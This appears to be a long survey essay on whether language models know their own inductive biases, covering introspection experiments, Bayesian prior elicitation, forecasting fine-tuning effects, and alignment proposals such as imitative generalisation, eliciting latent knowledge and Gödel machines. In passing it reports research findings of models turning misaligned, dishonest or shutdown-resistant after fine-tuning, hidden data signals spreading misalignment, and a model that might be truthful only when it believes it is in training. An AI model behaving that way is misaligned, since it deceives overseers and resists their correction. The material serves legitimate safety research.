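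### Noticing an altered internal state

In a separate line of work, researchers change a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, and test whether it can detect the change. For instance, they may add a pattern associated with the word "bread" and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic first showed that Claude models could sometimes detect such changes.

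*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) investigates how open models detect such injections. With several prompts, the models detected injections at moderate rates and never reported one when there was none. Some internal features respond to the injection and suppress other features that would produce the answer "no". One model, Gemma 3 27B, detected 10.8% of injections at one strength. Removing its learned tendency to refuse requests raised this to 63.8%, but also caused false alarms in 7.3% of the trials without an injection. Before any training as an assistant, the same model reported injections about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another family of models, the ability to detect injections appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

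Here the model has information that someone reading only the conversation couldn't have. But Singh and colleagues question what the model detects. They added prompts that push a model towards a concept through the text alone, and four open models often mistook these for injections, so the models may only be detecting that something is unusual. In another type of experiment, where models learn to predict labels computed from their own activations, simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models.

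An outsider with access to the activations can do better still. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), a model reads nine sentences while the researchers disturb its internal processing of one, and it must say which. After an early stage of OLMo 3 32B's training, a simple classifier reading its activations found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model did no better than chance. By the end of basic training, the model reached 89.6% and the classifier 99.1%. The classifier had the advantage of 288 labelled examples. But it also found the sentence 37.2% of the time in the network before any training, when chance is 11.1%. Much of this information is therefore there because of how the network passes signals along.

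These experiments concern a model's state at one moment. A model could detect an injected thought about bread without being able to predict how it will generalise from new data.

### Whether there is a single prior to report

If a language model learns from the examples in its prompt as a Bayesian would, it has a prior, and we can compare its description of that prior with the prior its predictions imply.

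*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) borrows a method from psychology. To find a learner's prior for a coin's bias, start with any bias θ and generate some tosses from it. Show the learner the tosses, ask it to estimate the bias, generate new tosses from its estimate and repeat. The study ran 100 such chains with GPT-4. Suppose the current estimates follow the prior p(θ). The tosses d then have their overall probability p(d), and a learner that answers by drawing from its posterior returns θ with probability

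Σ p(d) · p(θ | d) = p(θ),

where the sum is over all possible tosses. The estimates therefore continue to follow the prior, and under mild conditions chains with other starting points approach it too.

The method fails if the learner always gives its most probable answer, a problem that *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 0.2, with prior probability 60%, or 0.8, with prior probability 40%, and the learner sees one toss each round. A learner that draws its answers from its posterior will, in the long run, answer 0.2 in 60% of rounds. A learner that always gives the likelier answer will say 0.8 after heads and 0.2 after tails. In the long run it will give each answer half the time, and we would infer the wrong prior.

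The method also assumes that the model learns from its prompt as a Bayesian would. A Bayesian's beliefs have the *martingale property*, meaning that the expected future probability equals the present one, as a logical inductor's does in the long run. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found violations of this property in three experiments and rejected the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. Later work extends the test to a model's own thinking. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether a model's starting belief predicts which way that belief will move, as when a model at 80% usually ends up higher and one at 20% usually lower. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the property to the successive answers a model generates itself, which shouldn't shift its beliefs in any systematic direction.

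A more direct approach is to ask a model for its prior and also infer the prior from its predictions. *AutoElicit* (2024) tells a model what kind of rule to use, such as a linear one, collects its predictions for many inputs and finds the coefficients that fit them best. If the model is using that kind of rule, the distribution of the coefficients shows its prior, which one can compare with the prior it stated.

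Other researchers use Bayes' rule to check whether stated probabilities are consistent with one another. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that consistency rose with model size, with a correlation of 0.91 between consistency and the logarithm of the number of parameters. But every model changed its beliefs less than the evidence required. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared the posteriors that people and models reported with those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. In one task, both people and models came close to Bayes' rule but deviated from it significantly. In another, 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios were infinite, meaning that the model gave the evidence zero probability under one of the hypotheses. Bayes' rule then requires a posterior of 100% for any prior that allows both hypotheses, yet about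 a quarter of the model's stated posteriors were below 95%.

The newest results, from October 2026, suggest that a model may have no single prior to report. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) asked models for related probabilities in separate conversations and looked for *Dutch books*, sets of bets that each seem fair at the stated probabilities but together guarantee a loss. For example, a model that gives rain a probability of 0.6 in one conversation and no rain a probability of 0.5 in another would pay $1.10 for two bets that return $1 in total. The study found Dutch books across conversations, but models became consistent when they had access to their earlier answers. Because the models can apply the rules of probability, the study attributes the inconsistency to the lack of a lasting representation shared across conversations.

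When models updated their beliefs without reasoning, their success on later tasks was at least 30% lower than with exact Bayesian updating. Reasoning also made this gap much smaller, and the remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic. But a model that reads its earlier answers and reasons carefully may only be keeping its statements consistent with one another. In a new conversation without those answers, it may start from different probabilities, so the prior it states in one conversation may not be the one behind its predictions in the next.

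## Whether language models can foresee how further training will change them

Part of a model's inductive bias is how it will respond to new training data, and even a perfect description of its present habits would leave this out. This matters in practice because developers routinely fine-tune models, and the results have repeatedly surprised them.

### Insecure code and its side effects

The best-known surprise is emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, and it did so for more than 80% of new requests. But it also gave violent advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans in conversations unrelated to code.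 On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1.

Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Since the insecure answers were identical in both cases, the difference must come from the requests. Betley and his colleagues suggest that the model generalises from the intent its answers seem to show. They write that the original result surprised even researchers in the field.

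The problem also affects commercial models. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset that was meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills but turned out to make it more dishonest.

### Why a forecast is harder than a description

A model predicting its own next answer uses the same weights that will produce that answer, but a model predicting the effects of fine-tuning has to predict the behavior of weights that don't exist yet. Those weights depend on a long series of small adjustments, and even one adjustment takes billions of multiplications, far too many for a model to work through while it considers a question. A model with access to its own weights could find out by training a copy of itself, but any outsider with the weights could run the same test.

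Without such a test, the model must predict the effects of training some other way. It may draw on general knowledge about AI, using descriptions in its training data of how language models usually respond to data of some kind. Or it may somehow detect which of its own tendencies are linked, so that strengthening one will strengthen another. Only the second method would be self-knowledge. Training a model to forecast better may also change the behaviour it is forecasting, since Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model to describe its behaviour can change that behaviour.

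### Spillover between traits

The most direct test so far is from October 2026. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, chose 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism, power-seeking, sycophancy and willingness to help with harmful requests. They worked with three models: Qwen3.5-9B, the base version of the same model (before its training as an assistant), and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They instilled one trait at a time and then measured all the others. They had four ways of instilling a trait, though not every model received all four:

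- a system prompt, which is a standing instruction to show the trait
- eight example answers placed in the prompt
- fine-tuning on 50 such answers
- reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for showing the trait

Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait in question. If s is the score, let q = (s + 0.5)/101. The level of trait B in a model X is

z_B(X) = (1/σ_B) × the average of ln(q/(1 − q)) over the test questions,

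where σ_B is the standard deviation of these logarithms for single questions, across all versions of the model made by the same method. The *spillover* from trait A to trait B is then

S(A→B) = z_B(model with A instilled) − z_B(original model).

The logarithm gives more weight to changes near the ends of the scale, where even small ones can matter a great deal. Before the division by σ_B, a rise from 95 to 99 counts as 1.34, compared with 0.16 for a rise from 50 to 54.

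The team left out 24 of its 240 runs because those runs failed to instil the intended trait. In the other 216, the average spillover onto other traits was typically about a quarter of the change in the intended trait. Some of this spillover was hard to guess. For example, fine-tuning on cooperative answers made the models more compliant with harmful requests (+0.84) and more punitive (+0.62), and fine-tuning them to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10.

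Hunter and his co-authors then asked each model whether fine-tuning on one trait would raise, lower or not change another. They asked directly, or after the model had reflected on a theory of how fine-tuning selects a persona, or with five training examples in place of each trait's name and definition. The models could reason before answering. They got the direction right 60% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5, forecasting for them, got it right 64% of the time. These percentages are difficult to judge alone, because a forecaster that always named the more common direction might also beat 50%. Rank correlations with the measured spillover from fine-tuning are more informative:

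| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Spillover in the opposite direction, from B to A | 0.18 |
| Qwen3.5-9B's forecast about itself | 0.23 |
| The other two models' forecasts about themselves | 0.24 and 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning the same model on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| A system prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
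| Average effect of fine-tuning on the other traits | 0.58 |
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |

### What the models had to know

Opus made one set of forecasts and applied it to all three models, so it can't have used anything specific to any of them. It still did slightly better than the models did on themselves, so any privileged access they had helped them little in this test. But the comparison favored Opus. It is a far stronger model, it could read the test questions and scoring rules, and its score of 0.35 was the highest it got under different instructions, with the lowest about 0.21. The weaker models could easily have lost to it even if they had a little self-knowledge. Having Qwen and Nemotron forecast each other would have been fairer.

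The last row of the table suggests that each model had only a limited amount of individual behaviour to predict. A correlation of 0.71 means that the other models' results account for about half of the variation in ranks (0.71² ≈ 0.50). The remaining half includes noise as well as everything peculiar to one model. Because the team trained each model only once on each trait, we can't tell how much of that half any forecaster could have predicted.

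The models also failed to foresee the average effect of fine-tuning on other traits, which predicts spillover fairly well without any information about which trait the training targeted. For Qwen3.5-9B, this average effect was a shift towards its own base version, with a correlation of 0.88 across traits. It claimed sentience more, refused fewer harmful requests and showed less concern for the user. Qwen's forecasts might well have been better if it had simply predicted that almost any fine-tuning would undo part of its training as an assistant.

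Hunter and colleagues acknowledge several limits besides the single runs. Larger models may behave differently. One language model did all the scoring. A second model's scores agreed closely with it (0.92), but people made only spot checks. The example answers never show just one trait, so some of the spillover may come directly from the data. I would add that no leading model forecast the effects of its own training here, though leading models are the first place to look for this ability.

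### Forecasting harm from the data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on a larger benchmark of more than 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception. For each question, a forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a given failure. The main score is the chance that the forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure increased than to one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

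Models forecasting the effects of their own fine-tuning scored 0.448, which may be no worse than guessing, where the expected score is 0.5. Failures increased in about 94 of the 426 test cases, and in a sample like this, random guesses would score at least that far from 0.5 about one time in eight. Leading models forecasting for other models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, so Chen and colleagues caution that the poor self-forecasts may reflect a general weakness at forecasting rather than a lack of introspection.

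Their own method scored 0.801. An AI auditor reads the dataset and rates how coherently it pushes towards the failure and how broadly it pushes towards misbehaviour of any kind. A simple statistical model combines these ratings with how often the failure emerged in other training runs and how often the target model already shows it. The breadth rating accounts for most of the method's performance. The target model's existing failure rate, the only input specific to that model, scores 0.410 alone. The benchmark measures failures with multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers may not match how it behaves in open conversation.

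Ye and his co-authors also found that most effects depend more on the data than on the model. Their automated search found 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in an unexpected way. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies. The search used a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models the team tried. Among the datasets that had fooled all three AI auditors, the figure was 53%. These datasets would be the most interesting to ask a model about, because general knowledge is not enough to predict their effects, which also vary more between models.

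Human experts did poorly at this task. When any behaviour that the dataset caused counted as correct, twenty-one machine-learning researchers were right in 63% of trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in 86%, where guessing would have given 50%. The model's score is inflated, because when it missed the intended behaviour it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets happened to cause. When only the intended behaviour counted, the model was right in 57% of trials and the researchers in 21%, where guessing would have given 12.5%.

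Sometimes a reader cannot tell from the training data how it will change a model. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training on number sequences written by a misaligned model can misalign another model, even after a filter has removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

### Forecasting from the network itself

Outsiders can also look inside the network before it is trained further. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to find the difference between a model's activations when it shows a trait and when it doesn't. The training examples that most strongly activate the pattern for sycophancy also produce the most sycophancy when the model is trained on them. The method flagged examples that an AI judge had not filtered out, including some requests for romantic role-play.

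Emergent misalignment is partly predictable in this way too. For each test question, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured the distance between the original model's internal representation of the question and its average representation of the training data. Questions closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. That is a strong correlation for a measure computed before training, but averaging the answers in groups of up to 20 questions and reporting the best-performing layer of each network probably both raised it. The same study found that bad advice rewritten as code, with its content unchanged, caused much less misalignment.

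Another approach is to estimate the effect of fine-tuning without doing it. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations over the training data and added the result to its activations while it answered test questions. The method predicted that Qwen3-14B would name the panda as its favourite animal 25.8% of the time after fine-tuning, and the actual rate rose from 13.4% to 30.0%. Other predictions were far off. For Ronald Reagan as favourite leader, the method predicted 22.0%, but the true figure was 98.4%. For New York as favourite place, it predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but the rate fell to 3.4%. The team also tried several strengths for the added activations and reported the best result, but nobody could know which strength was best before training.

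Narrower effects are easier to predict. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) forecast which passages a model will memorise word for word. Their forecasts scored at least 0.9 in most cases, on the same kind of scale as Chen's benchmark. For one of their measurements, they train the model on a passage for a single step, record how much better it predicts the passage, and then undo the step. A classifier built from one family of models also works on others.

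An untrained network contains information about how training will change it, and outsiders can extract some of it, but the model may not be able to use that information when it answers a question. The most encouraging evidence comes from reports that models make after a change. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that when learning to explain their own behaviour also shifts that behaviour, models give explanations that fit the new behaviour better than they fit the answers the models were trained to give. Binder's team had seen something similar. Models therefore seem to have privileged access to their current state, but these results don't show that they can foresee how further training will change them. Shenoy and colleagues, whose adapters also describe habits already learned, leave open whether their method produces introspection in the strict sense.

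### A test with near-twins

To separate self-knowledge from general knowledge of AI, an experiment needs models that change differently under the same training, even though an outsider would expect them to change in the same way. Researchers could use near-twins that differ only in their random starting weights, as Song's team recommended. They would fine-tune several copies of each twin on many datasets and keep the datasets to which the twins reliably respond differently. If there are none, the twins have no individual differences to predict. Otherwise, the researchers would give both original twins the same information and ask each to predict its own change and the other's.

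Suppose one dataset raises sycophancy by 20 percentage points in twin A and by 5 in twin B. A forecast based on general knowledge would be the same for both, perhaps 12 points. If A forecasts a larger rise for itself than B does for itself, and their forecasts also differ in the right direction on many other datasets, the twins have information about themselves. But if A forecasts an equally large rise for B, A's own tendencies are probably influencing its view of models in general, as seemed to happen with Blandfort and Pawar's models. The researchers should also give a stronger outside model the records of both twins' present behaviour, to test whether it can predict the same differences without access to the twins.

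Hidden signals would make the test much harder. One hypothesis, which Hunter's team gave Opus, is that these signals pass traits more easily between models with similar weights. If so, training on number sequences from a misaligned copy of A should affect A more than B, though a reader couldn't tell this from the numbers. If A predicted this and B didn't, the difference would be hard to explain except by the models' knowledge of their own weights. If both failed, we would learn less, because the task may be too hard for any forecaster.

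## What proposals that rely on a model's account of itself require

If a network can't predict how it will generalise, people can't rely on its forecast of what it will do in a new situation. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have proposed ways around this, such as replacing the network's inductive bias with beliefs that people have read and approved, or training the network to report information it has already learned. These proposals, and others for systems that improve themselves, rely on different claims about inductive bias, so they face different obstacles.

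### Replacing the network's bias

Suppose a developer has a dataset D of questions with known answers and wants answers to a new set of questions, D*. The usual method fits a network to D and runs it on D*. The results then depend on a prior that may favour networks with small weights or networks that the training procedure finds easily. Paul Christiano (2020) calls this a "somewhat strange prior" in *Learning the prior*. He would rather have the beliefs of a person who had studied all of D, but D may contain billions of examples.

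His solution is to let people judge beliefs and let a computer search for them. Let Z be a statement of background beliefs, such as a few pages of text. Beth Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation*, sets out a simplified version:

1. People judge how plausible Z is. A network learns to imitate these judgements, which gives Prior(Z).
2. People take Z for granted and judge how likely each answer y is for a question x. Another network learns to imitate them, which gives P(y|x, Z).
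3. A search looks for the Z with the highest value of log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y|x, Z), where the sum covers every example in D. Call the winner Z*.
4. People use Z* to answer a random sample of the questions in D*. A final network learns to imitate those answers and handles the remaining questions.

By Bayes' rule, the search in step 3 finds the beliefs that people would consider most probable if they could take all of D into account. Nobody has to think about more than one example at a time. The final network only has to extend human answers from a random sample to other questions from the same source.

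Barnes's example is a classifier for dog breeds. The people who label the photos know dogs but not breeds. Every husky in the training photos is on snow, but some in the new photos are on grass. Two instructions fit the training photos: "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a photo with a lot of white in its bottom half shows a husky". An ordinary network may well learn the second and misclassify the huskies on grass. People find the second instruction absurd even if they have never seen a husky. If both instructions give the training labels the same probability, the method chooses the first because the human prior favors it.

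Enough data can still outweigh the human prior. Suppose people consider the snow rule 10,000 times less plausible than the wolf rule. Suppose also that they give each husky label a probability of 0.99 under the snow rule but only 0.90 under the wolf rule, because its description is vague. Each husky photo then favours the snow rule by a factor of 1.1, so 97 photos outweigh the prior. Barnes points out that describing a breed in words is probably much harder than showing someone examples, and suggests adding diagrams to Z.

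The method uses a behaviour description and a fit claim, and doesn't need the network's program description or a range claim. Z* serves as the behaviour description, because a person can apply it to any photo and work out the answer. People make the fit claim, Prior(Z), themselves. They may be wrong about which beliefs suit the world, so the method doesn't solve Hume's problem of induction, but they would be relying on a bias they had been able to read.

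### Where the network's bias can return

The final step still uses a network, and training it on a random sample limits only its average error. In a comment on Christiano's proposal, Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a model that learns from N human answers, then answers 10N further questions, with a 1/(10N) chance of a catastrophic answer each time. If N is 10,000, the chance of at least one catastrophic answer is about 10% during training and 63% in use. Christiano agreed that such rare failures need a separate remedy, and he expected an image classifier trained this way to remain vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. Another commenter noted that two network architectures trained on the same human answers would almost surely disagree on some inputs, so the choice of architecture remains a bias.

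A larger difficulty is that Z, to compete with an ordinary network, would have to contain everything such a network would learn from D. A few pages of text can't do that, and Barnes doubts that even a long text could explain something like protein folding to a person. Christiano first imagined a Z far too large for anyone to read, with AI systems finding and explaining the relevant parts. He later expected Z to be about as large as the network's weights and to look much like them, and conceded that this might be "just a reframing of the original problem".

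Barnes describes one such Z, a neural network with notes attached to its parts, for example "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". A person could label a photo by running the network and reading the notes. But notes that call the snow detector a "husky detector" fit the training photos just as well as accurate ones. Barnes hopes that people would reject such notes after seeing that snow alone sets off the "husky detector", but they could do this only if they understood the network well enough to check. If a model writes the notes itself, the method also has the weaknesses of self-reports. For example, Shenoy's adapters reported hidden habits in models that didn't have them.

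### Scoring a whole set of beliefs

Step 1 also becomes harder as Z grows, because people have to judge how probable it is that everything in Z is true. *Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, Shah and Hubinger, 2022) shows why with an example of five sentences, four of which are different ways of saying that huskies look like wolves. The fifth is "Tomatoes are usually red". If each sentence has a probability of 0.9, the four about huskies have a joint probability of about 0.9, because they are true or false together. Adding the sentence about tomatoes lowers it to about 0.81. Treating all five as independent would give 0.59.

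People can see the difference here, but a network could generate a long series of statements that changes gradually from huskies to tomatoes. Each statement would be closely related to its neighbours, with no natural point to separate the related statements from the unrelated ones.

Irving hoped that people could judge small groups of statements and that some formula could combine their answers. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) uses a four-sided die to show that pairs of statements aren't always enough. The statements "the roll is 1 or 2", "the roll is 1 or 3" and "the roll is 1 or 4" each have probability 1/2. Any two of them are both true with probability 1/4, and so are all three, because each case requires a roll of 1. If the third statement is instead "the roll is 2 or 3", the probabilities of the single statements and of the pairs stay the same, but the three statements can't all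 be true. Similar examples exist for larger groups.

Rohin Shah suggested using debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides who is right. One system might claim that Z has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, because its first half has a probability of 10⁻¹³ and its second half, given the first, 10⁻¹⁷. The other might accept the figure for the first half but put the second at 10⁻¹¹, which would give Z a probability of 10⁻²⁴. They would then divide the second half, and continue until they disagreed about a single sentence. Irving replied that the person would still have to judge that sentence in light of the rest of Z, and that nobody knew what such a debate would look like.

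Inconsistencies can also go unnoticed when people examine Z piece by piece. Irving takes an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, who argues that government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and that higher minimum wages make sense only if it doesn't. A model could defend both policies in separate debates without contradicting itself in either. Evan Hubinger proposed letting a debater point out what its opponent would have said about another question. He acknowledged that this would fail if an inconsistency involved too many statements to show to a person. Today's models are inconsistent across conversations, since bets based on the probabilities they state in separate conversations can together guarantee a loss.

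Barnes called imitative generalisation a research proposal rather than an algorithm, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes her as saying that no version yet seemed likely to work. Theorems about proof hardly affect imitative generalisation, because nobody has to prove anything about the network. The bigger obstacle is that people can't yet get a complete and readable account of a large network.

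### Asking a model what it knows

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to make a network report the beliefs it already has. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A part of the system called the predictor predicts what the vault's camera will show if a given plan is carried out. The system then chooses the plan whose predicted video looks best to people. But a video can also look perfect if a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering.

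The researchers therefore want to add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do well:

- The *direct translator* finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it in human terms. For instance, the predictor might store what is at each point in space, and the translator would look up where the diamond is.
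- The *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the plan and the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like the first two, so both reporters fit them perfectly. More data of this kind wouldn't help tell them apart. If people make labelling mistakes, the wrong reporter fits the data better. With 10 wrong labels among 10,000, the translator would appear to make 10 errors, while a perfect simulator would reproduce the mistakes and appear to make none.

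The reporter that training produces therefore depends on the network's inductive bias. The developer needs the part of a behaviour description that covers how the reporter will answer when people can't check. The program description is available, but nobody can tell from the weights how the reporter will answer in those cases.

Nobody has proved that training would produce the simulator. In Christiano, Cotra and Xu's approach, one person proposes a training method and another looks for any plausible situation in which it fails. Even an unlikely situation is enough to reject the method, because they wanted one that would work in the worst case.

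They also considered changing the bias by penalising reporters that use a lot of computation. The translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, while the simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning. But reproducing that reasoning takes little computation when the training questions are easy, and translating the state of a huge predictor may take more. The right training questions might give the translator the advantage, but the researchers couldn't guarantee it.

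The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, then held a contest for new ideas. One idea in its *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers change with what is really happening. For example, the diamond might be safe in one world, while in another a thief has stolen it but the video is identical. The simulator would give the same answer in both worlds and miss the reward. However, a reporter could also earn the reward by responding to some other difference between the worlds, such as where the thief is standing, so the reward alone wouldn't show that its answer depended on the diamond.

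No one has proved that an honest reporter is impossible, but the evidence on self-reports is a serious warning. The models that Blandfort and Pawar tested described themselves much as a general observer would describe any AI agent. That evidence concerns a model's dispositions, though, and a network might report facts about a diamond more accurately. Outsiders can extract some facts from a network's activations with a simple classifier, but training it requires labelled examples, which are missing here for the cases that matter.

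### Working out the answer from the network

ARC's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, still aimed to distinguish predictions in which the diamond stays from predictions in which someone tampers with the camera. ARC has since turned to a more general plan, which Christiano describes in *Returning to ARC* (2026). Researchers would explain why a network behaves as it does in training, use the explanation to predict how it will generalise, and then train the network to generalise better. An explanation might show, for example, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

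In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer describes how ARC would use the heuristic estimators that Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2022. ARC would watch for structure as it forms in the network during training and use it to improve an estimate of the network's behaviour. Given a description of the inputs the network will receive, the estimator would calculate something like the probability of a catastrophic failure. Developers would then train the network to lower that probability.

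The plan derives estimates about behaviour from the program description. According to *ARC's research agenda*, a critique from 2026, the plan's working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. That avoids one kind of induction, but the description of future inputs is still a fit claim. If that description leaves out a kind of situation, the estimates don't cover failures there.

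Löb's theorem and Rice's theorem don't rule out these estimates, because the estimates are open to revision and concern only the networks that people train. The main question is whether anyone can find the explanations. Christiano thinks explanations very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is about as easy as training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

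*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a further objection. A tendency to scheme may contribute nothing to a model's performance in training, so a search for short explanations of that performance could leave the scheming out. To include it without also including every other irrelevant detail, the search would need a suitable prior over explanations, and the critic didn't see where one would come from. ARC replied in 2026 that it had much clearer answers to most such questions than a year earlier, though not necessarily more comforting ones. That same year, Anthropic still listed eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

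### Leaving every kind of feedback open to correction

Learning the prior treats careful human judgement as the standard. In 2020 Abram Demski proposed a research agenda, *learning normativity*, in which no feedback is final. People could correct a system's answers, how it interprets those corrections, and how it learns from corrections to its interpretations.

For example, suppose someone labels a photo of a husky "wolf". Later she says that her labels for snowy photos are unreliable. Later still she says that she was tired when she made that remark, so the system shouldn't rely on it. Each later statement affects how the system should treat the one before it, and any of the three could be wrong. There is no natural last level, so Demski wanted the system to apply what it learned at one level to the others, without a perfect rule at the top.

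This means no one has to make a fit claim that can never be revised. But at any moment some program has to combine the feedback from all the levels, and that program has an inductive bias. Given the three statements above, one system might classify the photo as a husky and another as a wolf. More feedback could correct either system, but each system's inductive bias would also affect how it used that feedback.

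People also need at least a partial behaviour description of how the system learns, because they can't usefully correct a way of learning they can't see. The models that tried to forecast the effects of their own fine-tuning did too poorly to provide one. In practice, the lack of such a description is a bigger obstacle to correction than the endless levels. Those levels are a real problem for justifying the system's conclusions, but people correct one another's habits of reasoning without having solved it.

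### Changing only what one can prove

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* is the strictest design for a system that improves itself. It works as follows:

1. The machine starts with its complete program and with axioms that describe the program, the hardware, the environment and the goal.
2. While it does its ordinary work, it also searches for proofs about possible changes to its program.
3. It makes a change only after proving that doing so now will achieve more of its goal than continuing to search.

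The proof in step 3 accounts for better changes the machine might find if it waited. It also covers changes to the part that searches for proofs. Zhang and colleagues note that a single theorem therefore settles whether to improve the machine, whether to improve its way of improving, and so on.

The machine needs an exact description of its own program, which the recursion theorem can supply, and proofs about its behaviour. A proof may be feasible for a simple change, such as a faster sorting routine that always returns the same result. Replacing the proof searcher is harder because of the Löbian obstacle. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine will miss improvements it can't prove. The machine also takes its axioms about the environment, which are fit claims, as given. If they are false, it may prove that a harmful change is beneficial.

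Formal limits constrain this approach more than limits on self-knowledge do, because the machine never has to describe how it tends to behave. Even without those formal limits, nobody knows how to prove that a change to a large neural network will make it more useful in the world. Zhang and colleagues report that practical systems have replaced such proofs with statistical tests.

### Replacing proof with tests

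One of these systems, the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), rewrites the code around a language model, such as the code that controls how the model uses tools, and keeps an archive of the resulting agents. It compares versions by their scores on external benchmarks.

This requires much less self-knowledge. The system needs the program description of the code it changes, but it doesn't have to predict a change's effect, because it can make the change and check the score. Neither Löb's theorem nor inaccurate self-reports prevent it from improving. The score supports a fit claim about tasks like those in the benchmark, with the usual limits of tests.

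The best of many versions tested on the same tasks may have scored highest by luck, so the system could report steady progress without having made any. Testing on new tasks would reveal this, but someone has to supply them.

Later designs change what the test measures. Zhang and colleagues describe the Huxley Gödel Machine, which estimates how well an agent's descendants will do, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents. In the second design, a rising score may mean that the agents have improved or that the evaluators have become easier to satisfy. The design keeps the evaluators stable for a period, which allows fair comparisons within that period but not between periods.

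### Whether self-improvement needs a self-model

Zhang and colleagues argue in their July 2026 paper that a system can improve only so much through tests. They start from John von Neumann's idea that machines below some critical level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. Von Neumann connected this threshold with self-reproduction, and they suggest a similar one for self-improvement. To improve all of itself without help, a system would need to hold a complete enough description of itself, simulate its own operation and decide what to change.

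They use the recursion theorem to show that such programs exist, and prove that they are equivalent to the Gödel machine under a particular definition of rewriting. They present self-simulation as a "candidate necessary condition" only within their formal setting. Their claim that today's language models fall below the threshold is a judgement about how the models are built, and they say it doesn't follow from the theorem alone.

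They support that judgement with evidence that self-improvement soon stalls. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and revises its own answers, but the gains level off after a few rounds. Models often make their answers worse when they revise them without outside information about which are right. Zhang and colleagues add that no system in use has convincingly become better at improving itself, as opposed to better at its tasks.

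A simpler explanation for the stalling is that the models can't identify which revisions are improvements. The paper's own result on the undecidability of improvement implies that a complete self-description wouldn't fix this. The paper also acknowledges that even a system with a perfect self-model would be affected by model collapse, the gradual loss of variety in models trained on the output of earlier models. An outside test, by contrast, can identify a better version of a system that has no self-model.

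Von Neumann's argument also supports a weaker conclusion than the paper draws from it. His machine has to copy and follow its description, but it doesn't have to predict its own behavior. Similarly, a bacterium copies its DNA without simulating itself, and natural selection tests the result.

The paper makes a good case that a system which rewrites all of itself needs access to its program description, but a weaker case that it needs a behaviour description. Access to a program description is also easier to arrange than the talk of a threshold suggests. A developer could give an AI agent the files containing its weights and training code. The agent could then change the weights, train a new version and test it, even if it couldn't correctly answer any question about how it tends to behave.
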